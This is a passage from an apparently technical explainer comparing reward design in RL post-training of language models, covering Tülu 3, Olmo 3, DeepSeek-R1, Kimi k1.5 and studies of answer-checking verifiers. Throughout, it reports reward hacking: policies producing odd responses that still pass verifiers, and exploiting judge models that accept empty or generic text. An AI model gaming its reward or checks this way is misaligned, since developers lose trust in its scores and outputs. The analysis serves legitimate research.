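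Optimizing harder for the verified rewards also caused problems. Some 8B runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K and 84.8 on IFEval but tended to do worse on other benchmarks. When the team let the policy drift further on the constraint prompts, it sometimes produced strange responses that still passed the verifier. A verifier doesn't have a judge's preferences for the policy to exploit, but it can still miss part of what the developers want.

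### What Olmo 3 changed

Ai2 applied the recipe to its own base models in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which extended the RLVR stage of Tülu 3. Olmo 3 Think keeps the order of SFT, DPO and RL but changes the last two stages.

In Olmo 3, the RL prompts now cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, which Ettinger and colleagues describe as "both verifiable and non-verifiable domains". Coding adds to what programs can check, and a judge scores the responses to general chat.

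Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both call the stage RLVR. In Tülu 3, a response earned a reward only when a program confirmed that it was correct, whereas in Olmo 3 a model judge supplies some of the rewards. The name "RLVR" in a later report therefore doesn't rule out the use of a judge.

For preference pairs, however, Olmo 3 replaced the judge with the assumption that a strong model's response is better than a much weaker model's, an approach called delta learning. As in Tülu 3's relaxed-constraint pairs, the way a pair is constructed determines which response is labeled worse. The label is less reliable in Olmo 3, though, because a weak model sometimes gives the better answer.

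For the reasoning model, explicit judgement moved from the preference data into the RL reward, where a judge needs to be more robust.

Ettinger and colleagues say they widened the RL mix because earlier work on verifiable rewards had mostly stayed with mathematics and code, and they wanted a model that could also hold general conversations and follow instructions. They argue that the new preference pairs teach the model, through the contrast between responses, to reason in ways that imitation alone cannot teach, and that the pairs also prepare it for RL. They support the claim about preparing for RL with an experiment in which RL brought larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT.

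Tülu 3 reported a related result on GSM8K. RL from the SFT model eventually earned as much verified reward in training as RL from the DPO model, but it had to move further from its starting point, and starting from the stronger model usually gave better results on test problems. Both findings support keeping a preference stage before RL. That stage can help without a judge labelling the pairs, as it did for Olmo 3 Think.

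Olmo 3 also dropped the value model, the last part of the recipe that came from the preference reward model. Its RL method builds on GRPO, which compares rollouts with each other and so needs no value model. Tülu 3 had suggested this as a way to save computation after having to use an 8B value model alongside its 405B policy.

The strongest model in the family, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, followed in December 2025. According to Ai2, it is the result of continuing the best Olmo 3 RL run for much longer. Ettinger and colleagues compare it with Qwen3 32B, a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba:

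| Benchmark | What decides the score | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Stored answer | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| AIME 2025 | Stored answer | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 | Test cases | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| IFEval | Constraint checks | 93.8 | 86.5 |
| IFBench | Constraint checks | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Judge model | 69.1 | 75.6 |

Olmo's largest leads are in instruction following, which Ai2 had trained with programmatic verifiers since Tülu 3. It trails on chat, where it added judged rewards, although its score there is far above the 38.0 of OLMo 2's 32B model. Neither difference in chat scores can be attributed to the judge, because the models also had different base models and SFT data, and OLMo 2 did not write long reasoning before its answers.

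Ai2 has not repeated this work at the same scale in its 2026 releases. *Introducing Olmicro* presents five base models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, whose training stops before any stage that uses rewards. *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes a 4-billion-parameter research agent, trained entirely in simulated search environments, with a much narrower purpose than Olmo 3.

Alongside the main Olmo 3 models, Ettinger and colleagues released RL-Zero, a set of 7B models trained with RL directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. There are separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction following and general tasks, and one for a mixture of them. This makes the rewards easier to study, because researchers can compare training on one domain with training on several without having to account for differences in the earlier stages.

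The released pre-training data also matters for such comparisons. If a base model has already seen the test questions, RL may only need to bring out memorized answers. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which meaningless rewards raised scores as much as correct ones in such cases, so they removed overlaps between the RL-Zero prompts and the earlier training data. If the pre-training data is secret, an experimenter who swaps a judge for a verifier and sees no change can't tell whether the two rewards are equally good or whether the reward made no difference.

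## What did DeepSeek-R1 leave to reward models?

In January 2025, ten months before Ai2 released its RL-Zero models, DeepSeek-AI published DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with RL directly from the base model. Programs computed all of its rewards. For the finished product, DeepSeek-R1, the company added two learned reward models, but it used them only on general prompts and only in the last 400 steps of RL.

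The January version of *DeepSeek-R1* gave little detail about those reward models. A revised version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* later that year with a long supplement on the data, the reward models and several failed experiments. The team added technical details about the training data and the model's safety in response to peer reviewers, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

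### DeepSeek-R1-Zero used rules alone

DeepSeek-AI started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pre-trained model behind DeepSeek-V3, and skipped SFT. It used a template to prompt the policy to write its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. At each RL step, the policy wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, and each response's reward was the equally weighted sum of its accuracy and format rewards (R_rule in the equations below). Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 steps.

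DeepSeek-AI used no neural reward model to score final answers or intermediate steps on reasoning tasks. It says it avoided these models because it had observed that the policy can exploit them during large-scale RL, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the pipeline.

Early on, Guo and colleagues tried process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They found it hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning. They also found it hard to tell whether a given step was correct, because automatic labelling might not be good enough and labelling by hand would not scale. The models were useful for picking the best of several finished responses, but in large-scale RL the benefit did not justify the extra computation.

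The paper states this reason but doesn't test it with an ablation. Neither the paper nor the supplement gives scores for a run that used a reward model on mathematics, so readers can't tell how quickly the policy learned to exploit the reward model or how much accuracy it lost as a result.

Rule-based rewards also left R1-Zero hard to read and weak at chat. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and it scored 24.7 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 70.0 for DeepSeek-V3, which came from the same base model.

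### The stages from R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek-AI built R1 in four further stages and tested the model after each one. It called the three intermediate models Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

| Model | Training | What checked or scored the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Dev1 | SFT of DeepSeek-V3-Base on thousands of examples | Answer checks, readability rules, human annotators |
| Dev2 | RL from Dev1 | Rule-based rewards and language consistency |
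| Dev3 | SFT of DeepSeek-V3-Base on about 800,000 examples | Answer checks, DeepSeek-V3 with reference answers, readability filters, human annotators |
| R1 | RL from Dev3 | Rules for reasoning, reward models for general prompts, language consistency for both |

For Dev1, the team sampled several responses to each prompt from R1-Zero and kept those with a correct final answer and a readable format. A symbolic algebra program compared the mathematical answers, and simple rules removed responses that repeated themselves or mixed languages. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote the remaining responses in a more natural style, following example rewrites from human annotators, who also checked its output. Guo and colleagues say they did this mainly for product design reasons, since users prefer reasoning that reads like a person's first-person thoughts.

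The first RL stage, which produced Dev2, used only questions whose answers rules could score. A month earlier, the company had also used a reward model in DeepSeek-V3's RL to compare free-form answers with references.

DeepSeek-R1 used a model to judge some answers when building the data for its second round of SFT. The team sampled several responses per prompt from the first RL stage's checkpoint and kept only the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. For some questions, no rule could determine correctness, so the team gave DeepSeek-V3 the question, the reference answer and the response, and it generated an analysis and a verdict of correct or incorrect. Guo and colleagues call this a generative reward model. Because it always had a reference answer, it functioned as an answer-matching model.

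The prompt for this judge defined a correct response as one that agreed with the reference in both reasoning and conclusion, without errors or omissions. An incorrect response contained major errors or missed the point of the question. A response with the right conclusion and one small slip fits neither definition, so the prompt left its classification to DeepSeek-V3. Guo and colleagues do not report how many of the 600,000 examples went through the judge or how often it was wrong. They write that rules have held up well against reward hacking, as have language models that compare an answer with a reference. They found such models most effective for answers of a phrase or a single sentence, and less suited to long-form writing.

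The other 200,000 or so examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. Many came from DeepSeek-V3's SFT data. For some of them, DeepSeek-V3 wrote a chain of reasoning to go before the answer, and human annotators verified the outputs.

Mathematics (395,285) and code (211,129) make up about three-quarters of the 804,745 examples. Science and logic have only about 10,000 each.

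The team started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base to train Dev3, rather than continuing from Dev2. Dev3 could therefore gain what the policy had learned in the first RL stage only through examples that the policy generated and the filters kept. Here the team used the judge to filter SFT data, where its errors carry less risk than in an RL reward.

### Which prompts had a verifier

The supplement lists the RL prompts by type:

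| Type | Prompts | What decides the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Match with a stored number, expression or equation |
| Code | 17,000 | Test cases |
| Science (STEM) | 22,000 | Match with the correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Match with the correct option or number |
| General | 66,000 | Helpfulness or safety reward model |

The accompanying text mentions 8,000 bug-fixing problems alongside the 17,000 code questions, and 12,000 harmlessness questions alongside the 66,000 general ones, so the totals in the table may be too low.

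DeepSeek-AI was able to use rule-based rewards partly because it chose questions whose answers rules could check. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. All the science questions are multiple choice with four to eight options, so a program only has to compare the model's letter with the correct one. This makes the check reliable but the reward less informative, because a model that guesses at random would be right between 12.5 and 25 per cent of the time.

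Even where a verifier exists, it may be too slow for RL. The bug-fixing problems come from GitHub issues with unit tests, but such tests take a long time to run, so DeepSeek-AI did not apply large-scale RL to software engineering. It attributes R1's modest gains over DeepSeek-V3 on software engineering benchmarks to the lack of large-scale RL.

A language model also helped create some of the test cases. DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote programs that generate test inputs for 7,655 competition problems from Codeforces and AtCoder, whose original tests are not public. The team discarded any test that a known correct solution failed, then selected tests that caught known wrong solutions. Existing human submissions thus provided a check on the model's work that isn't available for a model judging creative writing.

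### How DeepSeek-AI built the two reward models

The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses to non-reasoning prompts. DeepSeek-V3 generated the preferences using the prompt format of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses to difficult user requests. The judge is instructed to write its own answer first, then compare both responses with it, correct any mistakes, and consider whether each response is helpful, relevant and concise. It then gives one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better".

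Model judges often favour whichever response comes first, so the team had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times, randomly choosing which response to label A each time, and averaged the results. It kept only pairs with an average score gap larger than 1.

The supplement does not say what score each verdict receives, but suppose "slightly better" counts as 1 and "significantly better" as 2. Four verdicts of "slightly better" for the same response average exactly 1, so the pair is dropped. If one of the four is "significantly better" instead, the average is 1.25 and the pair is kept. If the judge slightly prefers whichever response comes first, and each response comes first twice, the verdicts average 0 and the pair is correctly dropped.

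The team also kept preferred and rejected responses similar in length across the whole dataset, so that the reward model would not learn to favour long answers.

These precautions address two known biases of judges, position and length. They can't correct a preference that appears in all four of DeepSeek-V3's judgments. DeepSeek-AI says the aim is to capture human preferences, but no person compared the responses in these pairs.

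The filter may also have made the reward model less suited to RL. The model was trained on pairs with a clear winner, but during RL it had to rank 16 responses from the same policy to the same prompt, many of them probably close in quality. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which could magnify the reward model's errors when responses are this close. DeepSeek-AI does not report the reward model's accuracy.

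The helpfulness reward model has the same architecture as R1, with an added output for the score. It scores only the final summary that follows the reasoning, because DeepSeek-AI wanted the score to reflect how useful the answer is to the user while interfering as little as possible with the reasoning. It therefore does not penalise clumsy reasoning if the answer reads well.

The safety model instead classifies one response at a time as safe or unsafe. DeepSeek trained it on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled under written guidelines. The model reads the whole response, including the reasoning, because the reasoning can also contain harmful content.

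Safety tests of the finished model support the decision to include the reasoning. HarmBench is a benchmark of harmful requests, and a higher score means safer responses. Without an external filter, R1 scored 58.0 when its reasoning was hidden and 35.0 when it was visible. Guo and colleagues trace much of R1's weakness on this benchmark to requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics.

The same tests suggest that the safety reward had a limited effect. GPT-4o judged 25.2 per cent of R1's responses to the company's own set of 1,120 questions unsafe, compared with 17.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. When the team added jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into answering, the unsafe share was 85.9 per cent for R1 and 36.4 per cent for V3. R1 refused only 5.6 per cent of the original questions, so it had not learned to earn the safety reward by refusing everything.

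DeepSeek-AI reports no safety scores for Dev3, so it is unclear whether the last stage made the model safer. In its own service, DeepSeek-AI uses keywords to flag suspicious conversations and another judge, DeepSeek-V3, to review them against written standards. This reduced unsafe responses to 8.5 per cent on the original questions and 4.3 per cent on the jailbreaks, but raised refusals to 27.3 and 87.3 per cent respectively.

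### How the rewards fit together in the final stage

*DeepSeek-R1* gives the reward for the second RL stage in three equations, numbered 8 to 10 in the paper:

R = R_reasoning + R_general + R_language

R_reasoning = R_rule

R_general = R_reward-model + R_format

The first equation looks as if every response received all three rewards, but it describes a batch that contains different kinds of prompt. Because each general prompt goes to only one of the two reward models, a single response earns one of these sums:

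| Prompt | Reward for one response |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, code, science or logic | Accuracy + format + language consistency |
| General, helpfulness set | Helpfulness score + format + language consistency |
| General, safety set | Safety score + format + language consistency |

No response gets both an accuracy reward and a preference score, the combination that made results worse in Tülu 3's experiment on GSM8K.

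For general prompts, the balance between the parts of the reward is harder to work out. The language reward lies between 0 and 1, but DeepSeek-AI does not report the range of the preference scores or how much they vary among responses to the same prompt. That variation determines the scores' influence in GRPO. If they typically varied by a point or more, a few stray foreign words would have made little difference.

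### Why the preference rewards came last

The second RL stage lasted 1,700 steps. For the first 1,300, the policy trained only on reasoning prompts with rule-based rewards. DeepSeek-AI added general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400 steps, because it had found that training longer with the preference reward could lead to reward hacking.

This was a small amount of training. The second stage kept most settings from the first, which used 32 questions per step. If that number stayed the same, 400 steps covered at most 12,800 questions. Even if all of these were general prompts, they would be fewer than a fifth of the 66,000 available. General prompts make up 45 per cent of the RL prompts in the supplement's table, but a much smaller share of those used in training.

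The evidence for stopping early is one chart from a run that used the helpfulness reward model. Over about 700 steps, the reward score climbs while the pass rate on Codeforces programming problems falls. The pass-rate axis runs only from 28 to 36 per cent, so the fall is at most about eight percentage points. Guo and colleagues attribute it to reward hacking, which they say can show up as worse performance on complex reasoning.

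The figure supports the conclusion that training for longer against this reward harmed the model's programming. It is weaker evidence of reward hacking, because the reward is supposed to reflect helpfulness on general prompts, while Codeforces measures programming. Even with a perfect reward model, a policy could become more helpful while forgetting some of its programming. To show hacking directly, the team would have needed an independent measure of helpfulness, such as human ratings of responses from the start and end of the run. If those ratings had stayed flat or fallen while the reward rose, that would have been strong evidence of hacking.

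Guo and colleagues also do not describe the mix of prompts in this experiment or show the Codeforces curve for the same training without the preference reward. If the run contained few programming problems, Codeforces performance might have declined somewhat with any reward.

In its discussion of limitations, DeepSeek-AI says that a dependable reward is hard to construct for tasks such as writing, and that scores assigned by a model become easier to exploit as training goes on. For those tasks, it used human-annotated supervised examples and ran RL for only a few hundred steps. It hoped that a more robust reward model would eventually remove this limit.

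### The language-consistency reward

Language consistency is the only reward in the recipe that DeepSeek-AI tested by training with and without it. The team used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained on R1's outputs and also tended to mix languages during RL.

Consistency gradually declined over about 5,000 steps without the reward but stayed stable with it. AIME accuracy was about the same in both runs, but the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, was slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek-AI kept the reward anyway because it makes the reasoning easier to read.

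This is a true ablation, although the model was about a hundredth the size of R1. It showed worse coding performance and better consistency. It is plausible that people prefer the more consistent text, but the team doesn't report testing this with readers.

All the RL questions were in Chinese or English, and even with the reward, R1 may reason and reply in English when a user writes in another language.

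### What the scores at each stage show

The paper reports scores for each intermediate model. The benchmarks below include three programming tests, two mathematics competitions (AIME and the Chinese CNMO), the instruction-following test IFEval, and two general chat tests.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
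| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

From Dev3 to R1, scores rise by 25.5 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 16.7 on ArenaHard, but by only 1.7 on AIME. DeepSeek-AI concludes that the last training stage mainly improved instruction following and user preference, and that mathematics and code gained little because earlier stages had already trained them heavily.

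The preference reward is the most likely cause of the jump in chat scores, since more training on verifiable problems does not seem to improve them much. In the first RL stage, which used only rule-based and language consistency rewards, AIME rose by 15 points from Dev1 to Dev2, but AlpacaEval rose by only 5.7 and ArenaHard fell by 3.8.

But the last stage changed several things at once. It added 1,300 steps of rule-based RL to a new starting model, and it was the first stage to use RL on general prompts. DeepSeek-AI introduced the preference reward at the same time as those prompts and reports no run without that reward.

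Programming did not follow the pattern DeepSeek-AI describes. The Codeforces rating rose by 283 points in the last stage, more than in any earlier one, and the score on Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing test, rose by 8.5. So after 400 steps with the preference reward, the finished model was no worse at programming than Dev3. But the Codeforces rating may have been higher at the end of the 1,300 rule-based steps and then fallen during those 400.

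The chat scores also need some caution because the tests closely resembled the training. GPT-4 Turbo judges both benchmarks and was given only the final summary, the same part that the helpfulness model scores. The ArenaHard judge's instructions are identical to those DeepSeek-V3 used to label the reward model's training pairs. A policy that learned to satisfy those instructions would score well on ArenaHard whether or not users liked its answers more.

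This overlap probably doesn't explain the whole gain. AlpacaEval uses a different, much shorter prompt, and R1 improved even more on it. The tests also used a different judge model from the one that supplied the training labels, though the two may favor similar answers. R1's score on IFEval, which uses no judge, rose by 5.2 points. R1 also outscored DeepSeek-V3, the model whose preferences it had learned from, which scored 70.0 on AlpacaEval and 85.5 on ArenaHard.

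Human votes offer some independent support. On 24 January 2025, R1 tied for first place with OpenAI's o1 and an experimental Gemini model from Google in Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking, which is based on people's choices between two anonymous responses. People evidently liked the finished model, but Dev3 was never ranked, so we can't tell from the votes how much of R1's appeal came from the last stage.

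Reasoning did not improve at every stage. On CNMO, R1-Zero scored 88.1 and R1 scored 78.8. The reward models are unlikely to be the cause, because the score had already dropped at Dev1, before training used them, and the last stage raised it slightly.

DeepSeek-AI could have separated some of these effects without a new training run by publishing the scores at step 1,300 of the last stage. Any gain up to that step would have come from rule-based RL, and any gain after it from the 400 steps that included general prompts and the preference reward. Separating the effect of the reward from that of the prompts would have required another 400-step run with the general prompts but without the preference reward.

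## Why use a model to check answers that have a reference?

A program that compares strings can reject a correct answer because it is written differently from the reference. For example, if the stored answer is a² − 4, the program rejects a policy's answer of (a + 2)(a − 2), although the two are equal. The Kimi Team gives this example in *Kimi k1.5* to explain why it trained models to check mathematics answers. It used a model to set the reward in RL, while DeepSeek-AI used one to check answers when filtering SFT data for R1.

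A program that does symbolic algebra can expand the brackets and accept this answer, but other cases need more rules. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of equivalent answers, such as 0.5π and 90° in a geometry problem, or "3 hours" and "180 minutes". A language model may recognise these without a rule for each, but it may also accept a wrong answer, which a strict program rarely does.

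### Kimi k1.5's two answer-matching models

The Kimi Team trained two models to check answers against a reference. The first, trained on about 800,000 examples, returns a single number that indicates whether the response is correct. The second, trained on about as many examples, each with written reasoning, works through the comparison step by step before it gives a verdict.

In manual spot checks, the first model was right about 84.4 per cent of the time and the second, which the team used in RL, 98.5 per cent. The team doesn't say how many verdicts it checked, which matters for a figure so close to 100. If the sample had been 200, 98.5 per cent would mean three mistakes, and the true error rate could easily be twice as high. The team also doesn't report how many of the errors were wrong answers the model accepted and how many were correct answers it rejected.

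The accuracy gap is a good reason to prefer the second model, but it doesn't show how much the policy improved as a result. *Kimi k1.5* ablates the RL algorithm and the order of the problems, but not the answer checker. A training run with the 84.4 per cent model, or with rules alone, would have shown how much the extra accuracy helped.

In RL, k1.5's correctness reward is 0 or 1 and depends on a stored answer or on test cases. *Kimi k1.5* describes no reward model or judge that scores RL responses without a reference, though Moonshot AI's later Kimi K2 used such rewards. For writing and general questions, k1.5 relied on SFT examples that human annotators made by ranking several responses from an earlier model and improving the best one.

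### Which problems the Kimi Team kept

Even a perfect answer checker rewards lucky guesses. The Kimi Team found that some hard problems have easily guessed answers, so it excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions, which it considered prone to this. DeepSeek-AI also excluded proofs but kept multiple choice for R1's science questions.

For general question answering, the Kimi Team also prompted a model to guess each answer without reasoning, and removed the question if any of eight guesses was right. This test is strict enough that it would remove about 90 per cent of four-option multiple-choice questions even if the model guessed at random.

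Many programming problems on the web come without test cases, so the team had Kimi k1.5 generate them:

1. The model read the problem and the instructions for a test-writing library, and the resulting generator produced 50 test cases.
2. The team ran ten known correct submissions on each test and kept the test if at least seven gave matching results.
3. It kept the problem if at least nine of the ten submissions passed every remaining test.

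Of 1,000 sampled contest problems, about 614 had outputs that a simple comparison could check. The Kimi Team obtained working test generators for 463 of these, and 323 problems reached the training set. The filter uses human submissions to catch faulty tests, but it doesn't show whether the tests catch faulty programs. DeepSeek-AI selected its generated tests partly by whether they rejected known wrong solutions, a step the Kimi Team doesn't describe.

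The last part of the reward concerns length. For several responses to the same problem, the team calculates

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct response receives a length reward of λ, and a wrong one receives λ or 0, whichever is lower. If three correct responses have 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, their length rewards are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. If the shortest were wrong, it would get 0. The team multiplies the length reward by an unpublished weight and adds it to the correctness reward. Because penalizing length could slow early training, the team first trained without the penalty and then applied a constant one.

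The length reward also depends on the answer checker. If the checker rejects a short, correct response, that response loses its correctness reward and its bonus for brevity.

### ByteDance's two verifiers

Other developers also used models to check answers against references. Qwen3's training included a judge of this kind, and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built two for the model described in *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025). That model's RL data included about 100,000 problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, over 80 per cent of them in mathematics.

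Before training, ByteDance made these problems easier to check. It turned multiple-choice questions into short-answer questions and rewrote some mathematics problems so that the answer was a whole number. To find errors in the reference answers, it had human experts review problems where strong reasoning models agreed on a different answer. A more accurate checker can't make up for a wrong reference, because it will only reject the right answer more reliably.

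The first checker, Seed-Verifier, follows principles written by people and outputs "YES" if the response and the reference are equivalent. The second, Seed-Thinking-Verifier, writes out detailed reasoning before giving its verdict. ByteDance trained it with RL, treating the verdict as a problem with a known answer.

| Checker | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on 456 human-labelled cases |
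|---|---|---|
| Seed-Verifier | Over 98% | 82.7% |
| Seed-Thinking-Verifier | Over 99% | 99.3% |

The last column shows a larger difference than ordinary use would, because ByteDance chose the 456 cases from those that Seed-Verifier judged inconsistently, such as whether 2¹⁹ matches 524288. On these cases, Seed-Verifier made about 79 mistakes and the second checker about three. On ordinary training examples, the two may differ by only about a percentage point.

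ByteDance says the reasoning also makes the checker harder to exploit. It says the more precise rewards are so crucial to the policy's reasoning ability that they justify the considerable extra computation. The accuracy figures don't test either claim.

### How often checkers are wrong

Huang and colleagues measured the errors of three widely used rule-based checkers. They collected 8,000 responses, two for each of 1,000 problems from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o compared each response with the reference answer, and its judgments served as the ground truth. Two people then labelled 1,000 examples, including some from general science, and agreed closely with GPT-4o (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

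Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. All three programs had precision above 99 per cent on responses from a strong 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Their average recall was 86 per cent, so they rejected about one in seven correct answers. The lowest recall on any of the four datasets was 78 per cent. On a general science dataset, Math-Verify, a popular checker from the company Hugging Face, accepted only 47 per cent of correct answers.

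Recall was also lower on responses from stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are more often in forms that the rules don't recognise. Rules that were good enough for one generation of models may therefore limit how much the next generation improves.

They then gave the answers that Math-Verify had rejected to several language models, which had to find the correct ones among them:

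| Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 17% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, no extra training | 68% | 49% |
| The same model, fine-tuned to check answers | 73% | 62% |
| xVerify-3B, fine-tuned, verdict without reasoning | 90% | 78% |
| general-verifier, 1.5B, fine-tuned | 90% | 86% |

Roughly one in six of the rejected answers was correct, as the precision of random guessing shows. The small untrained model found about half of these, but nearly a third of the answers it accepted were wrong. A hybrid checker limits the effect of such errors by using the model only on answers the program has rejected. In the study, this raised recall by about 3 points over rules alone and kept overall precision above 98 per cent.

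### Why a few false acceptances can matter

A false-acceptance rate of 2 per cent sounds harmless, but its effect depends on how many rollouts are correct. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 2 per cent of wrong ones (the numbers are invented):

| Correct rollouts per 1,000 | Correct answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded | Share of rewards given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
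| 500 | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 100 | 18 | 15% |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 66% |

On the hardest problems, about two-thirds of the rewards reinforce wrong answers, although the checker is no less accurate than before.

GRPO adds to the problem by giving a falsely accepted answer the most weight when every other answer in its group is rejected. A group of 16 wrong rollouts should give the policy no learning signal, but if the checker accepts 2 per cent of wrong answers and its errors are independent, there is a 28 per cent chance that it accepts at least one. If it accepts exactly one, that answer has an advantage of about 3.9, the largest possible in a group of 16 with rewards of 0 or 1. In a group with eight correct answers, one falsely accepted answer has an advantage of only about 0.9.

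False rejections, by contrast, do the most harm when nearly every rollout is correct, because a single rejected answer then has an advantage of about −3.9.

A checker's errors are unlikely to be independent. If a program can't read the reference answer to a problem, it will reject every correct response, and the policy will get no signal from that problem. Such a problem could also take up a lot of training under Kimi k1.5's method, which samples problems in proportion to their failure rate and so would pick those with broken checks most often.

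ByteDance drops prompts on which all rollouts succeed or all fail. This filter would remove the problem whose check is broken, but a problem that no rollout solved could stay in the batch if the check wrongly accepted one answer.

### What happens to the policy

Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with GRPO on the DeepScaleR mathematics dataset, changing only the checker between runs. With Math-Verify alone, the best checkpoint averaged 55.0 on six mathematics benchmarks. With a hybrid of Math-Verify and the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, it averaged 57.3, but training took 25.7 per cent longer. On the general science dataset, where rules miss more than half of the correct answers, the hybrid's lead grew to 3.6 points.

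These gains are modest, and the study reports one run for each checker, using a policy that had no SFT. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-Thinking* reports that scores from two RL runs can differ by up to 10 points, especially without SFT. However, the hybrid also did better than rules on a third dataset, and its lead was largest where the rules had the lowest recall, as one would expect if the checker was responsible.

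The fine-tuned version of the same small model had better precision and recall but was worse for training. After about 450 steps, the rewards it gave rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the policy's answers fell. The best checkpoint averaged 55.6, barely above the average with rules alone. Some answer-matching models accept empty or generic text that contains no answer, and a policy can learn to produce such text during RL.

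This result complicates DeepSeek-AI's statement that models that compare answers with a reference have been robust to reward hacking. DeepSeek-AI was describing its own, much larger models, so both observations may be right.

The Kimi Team and ByteDance both chose checkers that reason before giving a verdict. Both found these more accurate, and ByteDance considers them harder to exploit. However, Huang and colleagues found that checkers which write out their reasoning were generally easier to fool than xVerify, which gives its verdict directly. They suggest that a misleading response can steer the written reasoning. When they trained a policy with xVerify-3B, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and the policy reached 21.7 per cent accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3 per cent when trained with rules alone. They did not test the Kimi Team's or ByteDance's checkers,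 so a large model with enough training may still be able to reason about answers without being so easy to mislead.

### Answers longer than a number

Mathematics competitions mostly ask for short answers, which programs can easily check. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied reference answers that programs handle badly. Their mathematics problems came from Chinese schools and had reference answers averaging 34 to 54 words. They also used college exam questions from at least 48 subjects, including law, medicine and economics, after removing the multiple-choice options. By their count, only 60.3 per cent of the mathematics problems and 45.4 per cent of the exam questions had a single numerical answer that rules could verify.

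They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with three sources of reward. The first was a rule that checked whether the response contained the reference answer. The second was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model that compared the end of the response with the reference. The third was a 7-billion-parameter checker trained on 160,000 of the larger model's verdicts, a fifth as many examples as the Kimi Team used for each of its models. These are the scores with rewards of 0 or 1 and RLOO, an RL algorithm that, like GRPO, compares rollouts for the same prompt:

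| Reward | Mathematics | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 43.4 | 15.0 |
| Rule | 58.5 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.6 | 28.4 |
| Trained 7B checker | 63.0 | 28.1 |

Using the checker's probability for its verdict as the reward, instead of a flat 0 or 1, raised scores on exam questions to 30.6 with the 72B model and 30.0 with the 7B checker. For mathematics, the two kinds of reward gave similar results, probably because the checkers were nearly always certain.

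The gap between the two policies grew with more data. As the training set increased from 20,000 to 100,000 examples, the policy trained with the 7B checker improved from 30.8 to 35.0 on the exam questions, while the one trained with the rule fell from 26.2 to 16.9. In mathematics, the rule-trained policy's score peaked at 63.1 with 60,000 examples, then fell to 51.7.

Two features of the design favour the model checkers. First, the rule would give no reward to a correct paraphrase of a 40-word reference, and a stronger program might have done better. Second, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded the final test, supplied one of the rewards and labelled the training data for the 7B checker, so a policy that had learned to exploit its mistakes would have scored well. Su and colleagues found that Qwen's verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's (kappa above 0.86), which makes a large bias less likely but doesn't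 rule out errors that the two models share.

A more recent study led by Meta's AI research group, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), uses separate models for training and grading. It introduces the Principia Collection, a dataset of about 249,000 graduate-level problems. The answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions, which can all be written in many equivalent ways.

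They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on this dataset and on DeepScaleR, with three checkers. Each score is an average over benchmarks whose answers are mathematical objects, multiple-choice options or numbers. The base model scored 13.3 before training.

| Training data | Math-Verify (rules) | general-verifier (1.5B) | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
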